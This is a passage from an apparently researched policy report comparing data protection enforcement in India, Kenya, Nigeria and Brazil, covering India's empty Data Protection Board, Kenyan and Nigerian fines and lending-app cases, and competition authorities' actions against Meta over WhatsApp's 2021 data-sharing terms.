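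The order of the phases is also sensible and matches Rai's advice to create the authority before bringing in the duties. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, complains that India did the reverse and left the regulator to catch up with the law. On paper the Board came first, but the government left its seats empty, so nobody used the year to learn anything.

### An office with nobody in it

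Under the Rules, two committees recommend the members. The Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, chairs the committee that recommends a chairperson. The secretary of the IT ministry sits on that committee and chairs the other, which recommends the remaining members. Each committee also includes the legal affairs secretary and two outside experts.

On 6 May 2026, almost six months after the Board was established, the ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members. Candidates had 30 days to apply, and a further notice about the process followed on 6 June. An official told Hindustan Times that the ministry had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). On 26 November, the title of Verma's *DPDP Dilemma* (2026) still questioned whether the Board was ready.

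Appointing five people costs a national government almost nothing, so lack of money cannot explain the delay. The government has also built an online portal and advertised the posts, which it had little reason to do if it was content with a regulator that existed only on paper. A likelier explanation is that neither the Act nor the Rules sets a deadline for appointments, so nothing forces the government to hurry.

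The vacancy already affects consent managers, a new kind of company that gives people one place to grant, review and withdraw permission for many apps and websites to use their data. An Indian consent manager owes its duties to the individual, whereas the consent tools on European websites work for the site that installs them (Rijo, 2026, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*). Registration is open to Indian companies with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees. The ministry launched the application portal on 14 November, and the Board must assess the applications (IANS, 2026, *Personal data protection*).

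Officials can collect the applications, but it is unclear who could decide them. Under the Act, the chairperson authorises officials to examine papers and members to carry out the Board's functions, so without a chairperson nobody can delegate either task. Under one clause, a vacancy does not invalidate the Board's actions, but the Board still needs someone to carry them out. Applicants also need an independent certificate that they meet standards the Board must publish, according to IAPP's guide to the registration process.

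The harm from this is small so far. People cannot use consent managers before May 2027 anyway, so the applicants mainly lose months of preparation time.

### A court order that nobody could carry out

The vacancy did more damage in *Parth Sharma v. Union of India*, which Chaudhary describes. Sharma petitioned the Madhya Pradesh High Court, arguing that Instagram's plan to drop end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message, breached the right to privacy. Indian High Courts can hear such petitions directly under the Constitution, but usually send people first to any specialised body that offers an effective remedy. The central government's lawyer argued that the Data Protection Board was such a body.

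In April 2026, the judges agreed without examining the privacy claim. They gave Sharma seven days to write to the Board and gave the Board fifteen days to hold a hearing and issue a reasoned decision, although the Board had no one to hold a hearing at the time.

Even a fully staffed Board could not have decided the case, because under the government's notification its power to decide complaints does not begin until May 2027. The government's lawyer had pointed the court to this remedy, which the government had postponed for more than a year.

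The High Court kept the case open by asking to see the Board's decision at its next hearing, but it did not say what would happen if there were no decision. Chaudhary suggests such orders should let people return to the High Court at once if the Board fails to act in time. That would cost nothing, and judges could do it without waiting for the government. They may need to, since Chaudhary says judges are referring litigants to the Board in a growing number of cases.

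### If the Board is still empty in May 2027

*Compliance Without Court* (Somani, 2026) points out that the duties begin on 13 May 2027 whether or not anyone is there to enforce them. Companies will have to report every leak of personal data to the Board within 72 hours. India sets no minimum size, so a leak of ten records triggers the same duty as a leak of ten million. The reports are meant to let the Board order urgent measures to limit the damage, but it can do this only if someone reads them.

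Suppose a lender's scoring software rejects a woman's loan application because her file contains somebody else's debt. From May 2027, the lender must make sure that any data it is likely to use for a decision about her are complete and accurate, and she can demand a correction if she had consented to its use of the data. Unlike Brazil's law, the Act does not give her a right to have the automated decision reviewed. If the lender refuses to correct the data, she must use its complaints procedure before she can go to the Board. If the Board had no members, her complaint would go no further.

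Suing the lender is a poor alternative. The Act bars civil courts from hearing any matter for which the Board "is empowered", and it offers victims no compensation. The bar has been in force since November 2025, but the Board cannot hear complaints until May 2027. Until then, a court could reasonably hold that the bar has no effect because the Board is not yet empowered to do much, but a litigant could not count on that. Once the Board can hear complaints, the argument would be much weaker.

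Somani suggests other routes, such as complaining to the company's grievance officer and seeking remedies under consumer and information technology law. The competition authority has also pursued WhatsApp over its use of data. Each of these routes covers only part of the protection the new Act is meant to provide.

The vacancy also causes trouble for companies that want to comply. Somani worries that without Board decisions, they will have to guess what "reasonable security safeguards" or verifiable parental consent require. Although a ministry cannot rule on whether a particular bank's security was good enough, it can ease the problem by explaining the law in general. In October 2026, for example, the government issued an order clarifying consent for children and people with disabilities and the audit duties of large controllers, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent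 and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). Somani also expects Board decisions to settle which companies count as "significant data fiduciaries", the large controllers with extra duties, but the Act leaves that decision to the government.

Somani warns that breaches after May 2027 will still be punishable once India's Board exists, so a company that waits for the Board before complying faces an expected penalty that is low but above zero. The expected penalty depends on how fast a new Board could work. Brazil's regulator opened in 2020 and did not have a method for calculating fines until 2023. If India's Board took as long, a company that broke the law in 2027 might face no penalty before 2030.

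### A Board that depends on the government

Even with all its members, the Board would have narrower powers than Brazil's agency. It resembles a tribunal, since it decides cases and the government writes the rules. It can act on a report of a data breach, a complaint, a referral from the central or a state government, or a court's direction, but the Act gives it no express power to open an inquiry on its own initiative. Brazil's agency could check whether 56 organisations had named a data protection officer without waiting for a complaint, whereas the Indian Board would probably need a complaint or a referral first.

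The Act also makes complaining slightly risky. The Board can impose costs on someone whose complaint it considers false or frivolous. Filing such a complaint also breaches an individual's duties under the Act, and the penalty for that is up to 10,000 rupees. These rules are odd because the Board depends on complaints to find out what companies are doing.

Once it has a case, the Board has strong powers. It can summon witnesses, demand documents and inspect data, though it cannot seize equipment if that might disrupt an organisation's daily work. It can impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees for poor security and up to 2 billion for failing to report a breach or for breaking the rules on children's data. The sums are fixed, as Argentina's maximum fine was, but the government can raise them by notification to as much as twice their original level, which would preserve their value for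 about fourteen years at 5 percent inflation.

The government describes the Board as independent, and the Act requires it to "function as an independent body". Some safeguards support this. The government cannot cut members' pay after appointing them and must give them a hearing before removing them, and a separate tribunal hears appeals. Governments in other countries also commonly appoint the members of such bodies.

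Critics doubt that this is enough. *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?* (Siddiqui, 2026) argues that creating a regulator by law does not guarantee its independence, and that the Act's details give reason for concern. Members serve only two years and then need the government's approval to be reappointed. The Board needs the government's consent to hire staff, and the government can require it to hand over information. Senior civil servants chair both selection committees, and their departments hold large amounts of personal data.

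The critics have the stronger case when the state is the defendant. The government usually has no stake in a dispute between a customer and a shopping app, so a member's short term may do little harm there. But a member hearing a complaint about a ministry's database would be judging the people who decide whether to reappoint that member.

Much of the state may never come before the Board. The government can exempt any state body from the Act on grounds such as security or public order, and most of the Act's duties do not apply to processing done to prevent or investigate crime. The Board would therefore have little power over police use of facial recognition, even if its members had lifetime appointments.

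### How Indonesia's gap differs

Indonesia also lacks the regulator its data protection law calls for, but an Indonesian whose data a company misuses is better off than an Indian in the same position. The law's duties already apply, the communications ministry supervises for now, and prosecutors and claimants already bring cases. Indonesia still lacks routine supervision by a body that could inspect companies before anyone is harmed, approve transfers of data abroad and investigate other parts of the government. A ministry is poorly placed to investigate the government, particularly its own handling of data.

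India's gap is wider for individuals. They have no rights under the Act until May 2027, and after that they will depend on the Board for almost everything, because Parliament barred civil courts from hearing the same complaints. In Indonesia, judges and prosecutors can give the law some effect while the government drafts its decree. They have a much smaller role under India's law, so its protection depends far more on five appointments.

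## What have small regulators in Kenya and Nigeria achieved?

Kenya and Nigeria, unlike India, have data protection authorities with staff, budgets and decided cases. Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) started work in November 2020 and handles about 2,000 complaints a year with roughly 100 staff. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) dates from 2023 and can impose much larger fines than the ODPC can. Both have registered thousands of organisations and acted against lenders who humiliated borrowers. But Kenya's law makes it almost impossible to impose a fine big enough to matter to a large company, and Nigeria's commission hears from only a small fraction of the organisations it supervises.

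### Kenya's office

The ODPC began with very little money. Its first commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, asked the Treasury for 50 million Kenyan shillings (KSh) and got 11 million, according to The Standard's *Data commissioner laments Sh11m budget*. In the year to June 2025 the office had KSh 860.3 million, about 6.7 million US dollars, and spent nearly all of it. The 2025 figures come from its annual report, which the Office of the Auditor-General reproduces in *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*.

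The auditors criticised the office for employing only two people with disabilities, about 2 percent of its workforce, which implies that it has around 100 employees. That is about two for every million Kenyans, the same ratio as in Brazil. The office spent less than a quarter of its total spending on pay. It lists staff retention among its risks because companies want the same experts.

The office deals with more organisations through registration than through any of its other work. Schools, hospitals, insurers, betting firms and others in listed sectors must register whatever their size. A certificate lasts 24 months, and an organisation that keeps using personal data after its certificate expires commits an offence. In August 2026 the office published a list of organisations whose certificates had lapsed and gave them 14 days to renew, as Capital FM's *ODPC gives data handlers 14 days to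 renew expired certificates* (2026) reported.

The office issued 6,965 certificates in 2024/25 against a target of 10,000, and blamed the shortfall on applicants who did not respond to its comments. Some participants in Pisa and Nwankwo's roundtable feared that registration would use up a new authority's time, but in Kenya it also brought in KSh 57.2 million in fees, which covered about a fifteenth of the office's budget.

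The office resolves complaints quickly. Juma and Faturoti (2025), in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, the most detailed comparison of the two regulators, note that it commits itself to resolving each complaint within 90 days. It received 2,071 complaints in 2024/25 and resolved 1,988 by the end of the year. The remaining 83 are about two weeks' worth of complaints, so the office was probably well within its 90-day limit. It issued a formal decision, called a determination, in only 101 cases. The others could have ended in a correction, a settlement or a rejection, so the 96 percent resolution rate is weak evidence that people got what they asked for.

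The office can also act without a complaint, which India's Board probably cannot do. In the same year it completed 13 investigations on its own initiative, mostly because large amounts of personal data were at risk, and audited about 45 organisations, two thirds of them public bodies.

Its enforcement figures are less reliable. In one part of the annual report, the office lists 53 enforcement notices, which order an organisation to fix a breach, and seven penalty notices, which impose fines. In the performance table, it lists 16 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices. The office also reports handling 89 litigation matters, but says elsewhere in the report that it was involved in no court cases that year. The Auditor-General's opinion covers the accounts but not these figures.

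The accounts are therefore the safest guide to how much the office collected in fines. It received KSh 754,454 over the whole year, less than 6,000 dollars and under a tenth of one percent of its budget. Fines are a negligible source of income in Kenya, where registration fees bring in about 75 times as much, although Juma and Faturoti write that penalties contribute significantly to the finances of both regulators.

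The office's total revenue also fell, from KSh 910.6 million in 2023/24 to KSh 866.7 million in 2024/25, and a lack of funds limited its public awareness campaign to 22 of Kenya's 47 counties. Its plan for 2025 to 2029 would cost KSh 12.64 billion in total, or roughly three times its current budget each year. Kassait said the office would seek project funding and industry partners to cover the shortfall, according to Kenya News Agency (2025). Some of those partners would presumably be companies the office supervises.

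### Nigeria's commission

Nigeria's government IT agency issued the country's first general data protection regulation in 2019, but some organisations resisted it, arguing that the agency lacked the statutory power to enforce it. The Nigeria Data Protection Act of June 2023 settled that question by creating the NDPC with its own powers.

Juma and Faturoti find the NDPC less independent than the ODPC. Kenya's National Assembly funds the ODPC directly, while the NDPC depends on money from other regulators, which may give them influence over it. The NDPC's commissioner is also subordinate to a council. In both countries a minister can issue directives to the regulator, so neither is fully independent of the government. IAPP reported that someone had sued the Nigerian government for failing to fund the authority.

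Nigerian complainants also know less about how long a case will take. The commission should communicate its decision within 45 days of a pre-action conference, which is a meeting with the organisation concerned. But Juma and Faturoti found no time limit for holding the conference or finishing the investigation.

Vincent Olatunji, the commission's head, said in October 2026 that it had received 41,000 audit filings and registrations that year, up from 630 in its first year. According to EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level*, he put this at less than 5 percent of expected compliance. That implies more than 820,000 expected filings and registrations, though he did not explain how the commission set its expectation.

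The audits come through private compliance firms that the commission licenses, and in November it warned those firms against "sharp practices", as THISDAY's *Data Protection* (2026) reported.

In August 2026, when the Act was already three years old, the federal government directed its ministries and agencies to comply fully with it, according to *FG steps up data privacy enforcement in MDAs* (Nnamani, 2026). A week later, *NDPC begins forensic probe of UNILAG, Lotus Bank, Hackerbella* (Idowu, 2026) reported that the commission had begun a forensic investigation of the University of Lagos, a bank and a technology firm over the alleged unlawful use of students' data. The commission also told other universities and schools that had ignored its directives to comply at once.

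### What a fine costs a large company

The ODPC can fine an organisation up to KSh 5 million or 1 percent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The NDPC can fine organisations it classes as being of "major importance" up to 10 million naira or 2 percent of annual gross revenue, whichever is higher. For others, the fixed sum drops to 2 million naira.

Suppose a bank has revenue of KSh 10 billion in Kenya and ₦100 billion in Nigeria, and full compliance would cost it 0.1 percent of revenue in each country. Suppose also that a bank that breaks the law has a 0.3 percent chance each year of receiving the maximum fine. The 0.3 percent figure is roughly the ratio of penalty notices to registrations in Kenya in 2024/25, using the higher of the ODPC's two counts.

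| | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | KSh 10 billion | ₦100 billion |
| Percentage limit | KSh 100 million | ₦2 billion |
| Fixed limit | KSh 5 million | ₦10 million |
| Maximum fine | KSh 5 million | ₦2 billion |
| Maximum fine as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 2% |
| Expected penalty at a 0.3% chance | KSh 15,000 | ₦6 million |
| Cost of complying | KSh 10 million | ₦100 million |
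| Chance of a fine at which complying pays | none is high enough | 5% |

The bank's expected penalty in Kenya is less than the KSh 25,000 that a large organisation pays to renew its registration. Even if the ODPC fined the bank every year, the fines would cost half as much as complying. More inspectors would not solve this, because the law caps the fines.

In Nigeria a fine could deter the bank only if the commission punished about one offender in 20 each year, far more than the 0.3 percent assumed here. That figure is a rough guess. A bank that breaks the law conspicuously is more likely to be fined than the average registered organisation, while organisations that never register are probably less likely to be.

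Kenya caps fines at KSh 5 million or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is lower, so the maximum fine stops rising once a company's turnover reaches KSh 500 million. Juma and Faturoti suggest that legislators may have wanted to spare small businesses, but object that the rule favours large national and multinational companies. Their objection is right, because the 1 percent limit alone would have protected small firms.

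Nigeria's rule has the opposite fault, though a milder one, because it allows fines that are large for small organisations. A clinic classed as being of major importance, with revenue of only ₦50 million, could be fined up to ₦10 million, a fifth of its revenue, although the commission can impose less.

In 2023, Kenya issued more determinations than any of the other African authorities that Juma and Faturoti discuss, but its fines came to only about $124,700. That year, South Africa's regulator fined the justice department $279,000 in a single notice, and Nigeria fined banks and other institutions more than ₦350 million.

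Juma and Faturoti recommend that Kenya adopt graded fines like Nigeria's, and suggest a daily fine for continuing breaches. The ODPC began reviewing the 2019 Act in 2024/25. In November 2026 Kassait still listed legal reforms as unfinished, so the KSh 5 million cap on fines appears to remain in force.

### The campaign against abusive lending apps

In both countries, some apps that make small loans over the phone copy the borrower's contacts, and when a payment is late, collectors threaten the borrower or pester friends and relatives. Kenya's campaign against these apps is the fullest test of a small regulator's methods, because the ODPC used complaints, audits, fines and guidance together against one industry.

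The ODPC received more than 1,000 complaints and formally admitted 555, of which 54 percent, or about 300, concerned digital lenders. It audited 40 lenders and issued at least three penalty notices and five enforcement notices. Concentrating audits in one industry raises the expected penalty for companies there, because a lender that knew about the audits had good reason to think it might be next, while an ordinary Kenyan company did not.

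The best-documented case is against the lender Mulla Pride. Six people complained about it in 40 days in the autumn of 2023. Its collectors had bombarded them with calls and texts demanding repayment of loans made to people they did not know, and had threatened that it would get worse. The ODPC investigated the six complaints as a single case and examined whether the company had told these people that it was using their contact details. It found the company liable and issued an enforcement notice and a fine of KSh 2,975,000, about 60 percent of the maximum.

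As in Brazil's TikTok case, the company had the duty, so the ODPC did not need to take the app apart to learn how it had obtained the numbers.

After these cases, the ODPC published its *Guidance Note for Digital Credit Providers* in December 2023, and in May 2024 Kassait went through it with the lenders' association. Ayres and Braithwaite would have put advice before punishment, but by 2023 lenders had heard of the law and many had ignored it. The penalties probably gave them a reason to read the guidance.

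Some evidence suggests that lenders changed their behaviour. Citizen Digital's *Digital lender harassment has declined by 75%, Data Protection Commissioner reveals* (2024) reports that Kassait told the May 2024 meeting that cases of harassment and debt shaming had fallen by 75 percent since 2022. She credited the central bank, which had started regulating digital lenders that year. Kenya News Agency's *Harassment cases of borrowers by digital lenders decline by 75%* also describes a fall in complaints since regulation began.

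Kassait's explanation is believable because she had no obvious reason to credit another authority. The size of the fall in complaints is less certain, because some people may have given up on complaining and Kassait was speaking at the lenders' own event. A survey of borrowers would be better evidence. Still, the reported fall of three quarters is large, and it came while the ODPC was becoming better known, which should have increased complaints.

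Digital lenders in Kenya need a licence from the central bank, which gave the bank a sanction that the ODPC lacked. Only about 32 of more than 400 applicants had a licence in the figures that Juma and Faturoti cite. They credit the ODPC with these approvals, but the central bank issues the licences. A fine of KSh 3 million is a business expense for a profitable lender, while being refused a licence ends its business. Refusing a licence is the sanction at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

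Nigeria relied even more on controlling which lenders could operate. People reported more than 400 privacy breaches by lending platforms. By the end of 2023, the country had approved about 203 lenders and removed 47 from the consumer protection authority's approved list. Juma and Faturoti take this as a sign that lenders are becoming more committed to data protection. The removals are better evidence that an authority was willing to act than that lenders were more committed, since a removed lender can come back under another name.

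In one reconstructed Nigerian case, a borrower defaulted, and the lender threatened to embarrass him publicly, then got into his phone and sent out confidential information. When the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) called the company to a pre-action conference, it denied being a lender and said it had no connection with the phone numbers the collectors had used. The commission would have had to prove who ran the app before it could prove a data protection violation. That takes investigators who can trace phone numbers and payments, which is a different skill from judging whether a privacy notice is adequate.

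### Is Kenya ahead of Nigeria?

Juma and Faturoti concluded in May 2025 that Kenya had made measurable progress while Nigeria was still struggling with the foundations. Most of their evidence dates from 2023, when the NDPC was a few months old, and later events support only part of their conclusion.

Kenya still serves individuals better than Nigeria does. Someone in Kenya with a complaint about a shop or a lender can expect an answer within 90 days, and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) publishes enough about its work for outsiders to spot its inconsistencies. Juma and Faturoti found little detailed documentation of individual cases in Nigeria.

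Nigeria is probably ahead of Kenya on registration. Its 41,000 filings and registrations in 2026 are slightly more per person than Kenya's 6,965 certificates in 2024/25, but an organisation that both registers and files an audit may appear in the Nigerian total twice. Even so, Juma and Faturoti's description of a regulator stuck on the basics no longer fits.

Nigeria has also achieved more against a large foreign company. The NDPC brought proceedings against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over its handling of Nigerians' data, which ended in 2025 with a court-approved settlement. The consumer authority separately fined Meta 220 million dollars, a sum the company was trying to negotiate in September 2026, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

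Kenya's outgoing commissioner described a much weaker position in allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). She said talks with multinational technology companies are "always lopsided" because Kenya depends on other countries' platforms and cloud services. Nigeria depends on them too, so this dependence cannot fully explain the difference. Nigeria is a much larger market, and its regulator can threaten a fine that grows with the company's size, whereas the ODPC could threaten Meta with only KSh 5 million, or about 39,000 dollars.

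Getting Meta to settle was a bigger achievement for Nigeria than the terms of the settlement. Meta agreed to support two years of public data protection work, which the commission launched in June 2026, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). The programme covers public awareness, training for companies' data protection officers and for licensed compliance firms, and research on subjects including AI and platform governance. These measures may help Nigerians, but they do not change what Meta does with their data. Brazil's plan for TikTok, by contrast, changes the default settings of teenagers' accounts.

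The programme also gives Meta a part in training the people who check companies' compliance and in research on how to govern companies like itself. The NDPC says that the settlement does not limit its powers, which may well be legally correct. The greater risk is that an underfunded regulator comes to value the support and hesitates to bring another case. Kenya would face the same risk if its office filled its funding gap with contributions from industry.

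### The change of commissioner in Kenya

Kassait's six years ended in November 2026. She said some organisations replied "Who are you?" when the office first wrote to them, and she counts making data protection a national conversation among her main achievements. The complaint numbers support her, because few Kenyans would have complained to an office they didn't know about. She said that when deciding on penalties, the office considers how serious the violation was, how many people it affected and whether the organisation tried to put it right.

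She was less satisfied with the office's reach abroad. She wants legal reforms that would let it pursue cross-border cases through mutual legal assistance, in which states help each other gather evidence. She also wants Kenya to ratify the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection. Her main worry about AI was that organisations collect personal information for one purpose and then feed it into AI tools without telling anyone. The ODPC has issued guidance on this, but a company that uses foreign AI services may send the data beyond the office's reach.

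Kenya took about 14 weeks to replace her, whereas India had not filled a single seat on its Board in a year. allAfrica's *PSC Begins Search for New Data Protection Commissioner* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Public Service Commission had started looking for a successor. By 2 December Parliament had approved Lydia Chelagat Sitienei, according to Capital FM's *Parliament Approves Lydia Sitieinei's Appointment As Data Commissioner* (2026). Kenya's law also protects the commissioner's independence better than India's two-year renewable terms do, because Kenya's commissioner serves one six-year term and cannot seek reappointment.

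Sitienei takes over while the courts are still deciding what the office may do. In November the High Court set aside a KSh 1.25 million award that the ODPC had made against a clinic over its security cameras, because the clinic had not had a proper hearing. The judge also said that the Act gives the office no express power to decide damages (Rijo 2026, *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*). The complaint returns to the office in January 2027.

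## Have consumer and competition authorities done better?

Meta's largest penalty in Nigeria came from the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), not the data protection commission. The FCCPC polices unfair treatment of customers and abuses of market power across the economy. Brazil and India also had consumer and competition authorities before they had data protection regulators. These older bodies have wider mandates, and in competition cases they can impose much larger fines, so they may be able to protect people's data while the new regulators are still hiring.

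WhatsApp's 2021 change to its terms of service allows a comparison between authorities. On 4 January 2021 it told users to accept the new terms by 8 February, later extended to 15 May, or risk losing the app. Many people thought WhatsApp was about to start sharing their data with its parent company, Facebook (now Meta). According to *Inter-agency coordination and digital platform regulation*, a 2024 study of the Brazilian case, WhatsApp had been doing so since 2016, and the new terms mainly described existing practices and added a service for messaging businesses. Regulators therefore had to decide whether WhatsApp could make people accept the sharing as a condition of using the app. It had not imposed that condition on Europeans.

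### Nigeria's 220 million dollar penalty

The FCCPC took up the policy in May 2021. According to a timeline BusinessDay drew from the investigation report, it sent Meta an order to show cause on 10 June. Such an order sets out a regulator's initial findings and invites the company to answer them. The FCCPC worked on the case for 38 months, jointly with the data protection commission, which gained its statutory powers only about two years into the case. Meta offered a package of remedies in April 2024. The FCCPC judged the package inadequate and in July issued a final order with a penalty of 220 million dollars.

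*Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), by the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19, explains that the FCCPC treated breaches of data protection and consumer law as a competition problem too. When nearly everyone uses the same messaging app, people who leave it lose touch with friends and customers, so they have little choice but to accept its terms. TechCabal's *FCCPC probe found WhatsApp threatened to delete user accounts, collected excessive data* reports that the FCCPC argued WhatsApp gave Nigerians no way to opt out, threatened to delete their accounts and collected too much data. The FCCPC also concluded that the company treated Nigerians worse than users elsewhere.

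This theory requires little technical evidence. The FCCPC could read the condition in WhatsApp's notice to users and compare it with the terms offered in other countries. Another finding was even simpler to prove. Meta had not engaged a licensed compliance firm and had filed no data protection audit report for two years, according to ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million for violating data protection*.

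The FCCPC also ordered Meta to stop sharing WhatsApp users' information with its other companies until users actively agreed, and to return to its 2016 data-sharing practices (Global Relay's *Meta fined $220m for violating consumer laws and data protection rights* lists the orders). WhatsApp disagreed with the decision, saying that the 2021 update had explained how messaging with businesses would work and that the feature had since proved popular, according to Bloomberg's *Meta fined $220 million by Nigeria for WhatsApp data sharing* (2024). TechCabal reported that Nigerians tend to view such fines as shakedowns.

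Meta appealed to the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal, arguing that the FCCPC had denied it a fair hearing and had no power over data protection. On 25 April 2025 the tribunal rejected both arguments, upheld the penalty and awarded the FCCPC another 35,000 dollars to cover its investigation. It set aside one of the FCCPC's orders for lack of a legal basis, as FCCPC's *Violations* (2025) acknowledges. The years of notices and replies slowed the case but probably helped defeat the fair hearing argument. In Kenya, a court overturned a much smaller award by the data protection office because the office had not given a clinic a proper hearing.

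Collecting the money has been harder. The tribunal gave Meta 60 days to pay (Onyekachi, *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine*, 2025). Meta had threatened to suspend services in Nigeria, citing "unrealistic" demands and nearly $290 million in fines from three agencies (Nairametrics, *FCCPC reacts to Meta's threat of exiting Nigeria over $220 million fine*, 2025). Two months after the deadline, its services were still running and neither side would say whether it had paid (Techpoint Africa, *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine*, 2025). Africa Intelligence reported in September 2026 that Meta was trying to negotiate the sum, so more than a year after the deadline it had probably not paid in full.

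The data protection commission ended up with less. In February 2025, after 17 months on a separate case about advertising and transfers of data abroad, it ordered Meta to pay 32.8 million dollars. Meta sued, again claiming it had been denied a fair hearing. On the day the judge was due to rule, the two sides announced that they would settle. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), an investigation by the newspaper Premium Times, found that the commission gave up both the fine and its orders, which had required Meta to get specific consent before using people's data for behavioural advertising. In the settlement, Meta promised to use its "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards.

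Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times there was no strong evidence of a noticeable change in how Meta treats Nigerians' data. Ndatse was discussing the settlement, but the comment is also a bad sign for the FCCPC. According to Nairametrics, the tribunal had told Meta to restore Nigerians' control over data sharing and confirm by 1 July 2025 that it had done so, a change users should have noticed.

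### India's competition commission and the appeals

India's Competition Commission fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees (about 25.4 million dollars) in November 2024, a year before the Data Protection Board legally existed. According to JURIST's *Meta to appeal India penalty on WhatsApp privacy policy* (2024), the commission found that WhatsApp had imposed "unfair conditions" by making data sharing compulsory, and that the sharing made it harder for rivals to compete in online display advertising. The commission also banned WhatsApp for five years from sharing data with Meta for advertising.

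The ban was probably a bigger threat to Meta than the fine, but it was overturned on appeal. In January 2025 the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal suspended both, noting that the ban could disrupt the business model that keeps WhatsApp free (Legal Era's *Meta, WhatsApp move Supreme Court against NCLAT order*). On 4 November 2025 it upheld the fine and struck down the ban (The Week's *Supreme Court to hear Meta WhatsApp privacy policy case*, 2026).

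Accounts differ on how much of the commission's reasoning the tribunal accepted. Legal Era reports that the tribunal rejected the finding that WhatsApp used its dominance in messaging to protect Meta's position in advertising. The Hitavada's *Will comply with CCI directions on data sharing, WhatsApp tells SC* reports that the tribunal agreed that data sharing strengthened that position. Both may be right, since sharing data could help Meta sell advertising without being an abuse of WhatsApp's dominance.

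The commission then asked the tribunal to clarify its judgment and recovered some of what it had lost. The tribunal confirmed that users must have a choice over any sharing that WhatsApp does not need for its own service, including sharing for advertising. It gave WhatsApp three months to comply.

Meta and WhatsApp appealed to the Supreme Court to challenge the penalty, and the commission appealed to restore the ban. On 23 February 2026 the companies withdrew their request to suspend the tribunal's directions and promised to comply by 16 March. The main appeals were still pending, according to *WhatsApp to comply with data sharing directions* (2026), a summary by the Indian law firm Fox Mandal. The Court had also ordered that the penalty money Meta had deposited remain on deposit until further orders.

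WhatsApp promised to give users more control over whether it shares their data with other Meta companies, as Thyagarajan reported in *WhatsApp tells Supreme Court it will implement CCI order*. It must also give the Competition Commission of India (CCI) a sworn statement of compliance. The commission won a change to the product itself, but the deadline came more than five years after WhatsApp announced the data-sharing policy.

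India's consumer regulator has much weaker sanctions. The Central Consumer Protection Authority, which opened in 2020, can investigate unfair trade practices on its own initiative and order companies to stop them. But its maximum fine for a first misleading advertisement is 1 million rupees, less than 1/2,000 of the competition penalty. Individuals take their own claims to separate consumer tribunals.

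### Brazil's joint action

In Brazil, the youngest authority, the ANPD, did most of the work. It was about two months old when it sent questions to WhatsApp and Facebook, four days after the announcement. In March 2021 it recommended that WhatsApp assess the risks, explain its use of data more clearly and strengthen security.

A consumer association, Idec, then wrote to the ANPD, the National Consumer Secretariat (SENACON) and the federal prosecutor's office attached to the competition authority, CADE. SENACON, part of the Justice Ministry, is responsible for national consumer policy. Federal prosecutors can investigate companies and take them to court on behalf of the public. Idec argued that WhatsApp had denied users informed consent and that the companies' market power left people with few alternatives.

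On 7 May 2021, about a week before WhatsApp's terms took effect, the ANPD, SENACON, CADE and the prosecutors jointly recommended that the company delay the terms, keep the app open to everyone and adopt the ANPD's earlier recommendations. They also asked Facebook not to use data from WhatsApp until the authorities had reached a decision. The authorities acted quickly at first but took another year to finish.

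In May 2022 the ANPD, SENACON and CADE agreed that WhatsApp had met the recommendations. SENACON and CADE saw no need for further action, but the ANPD opened a separate investigation into data sharing between WhatsApp and Facebook, the issue that had originally alarmed people.

The prosecutors disagreed with the ANPD on several points, including legitimate interest, and started their own investigation. Legitimate interest is a legal ground that lets a company use data without consent when its reasons outweigh the intrusion. The ANPD had accepted it for WhatsApp's activities, but the prosecutors were not convinced that it covered all of them. They noted that authorities in Italy, Spain and Germany had also asked whether users' consent was informed or coerced.

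The ANPD began with 30 staff, which one official interviewed for *Inter-agency coordination and digital platform regulation* thought was enough for a tenth of the work it should do. Yet the other bodies agreed that it should lead, and CADE relied on its technical assessment without adding its own analysis. The older authorities gave the recommendations more legal weight, but apart from the prosecutors they did little of the investigating.

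The study suggests that differences in powers, priorities and pace explain why the four bodies reached different conclusions. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to documents and interviews with nine people. The interviews took place in March 2022, two months before the final meeting, so the interviewees could describe the process but not how it ended.

### Speed, fines and results

| | Nigeria | India | Brazil |
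|---|---|---|---|
| Who led the case | Consumer and competition commission | Competition commission | Data protection agency |
| Time from WhatsApp's announcement | 42 months to the penalty | 46 months to the penalty | 4 months to joint recommendations, 16 to the final meeting |
| Penalty | $220 million | $25.4 million | None |
| Appeals | Tribunal upheld the penalty | Tribunal upheld the penalty but not the advertising ban; Supreme Court appeals pending in February 2026 | None, as there was no penalty |
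| Payment | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Deposited during the appeals | Not applicable |
| What WhatsApp did | Little sign of change by 2026 | Promised users more control over data sharing | Followed recommendations on risk assessment, transparency and security |

The older authorities did better at imposing penalties and defending them on appeal. One reason is that competition laws allow larger fines. India's Competition Act permits fines of up to 10 percent of a company's average turnover over three years, and Brazil's competition law permits up to 20 percent of its turnover in the line of business concerned. Data protection fines in Brazil and Nigeria are capped at 2 percent for most large companies. But higher limits do not always lead to fines. CADE closed the WhatsApp case without a penalty.

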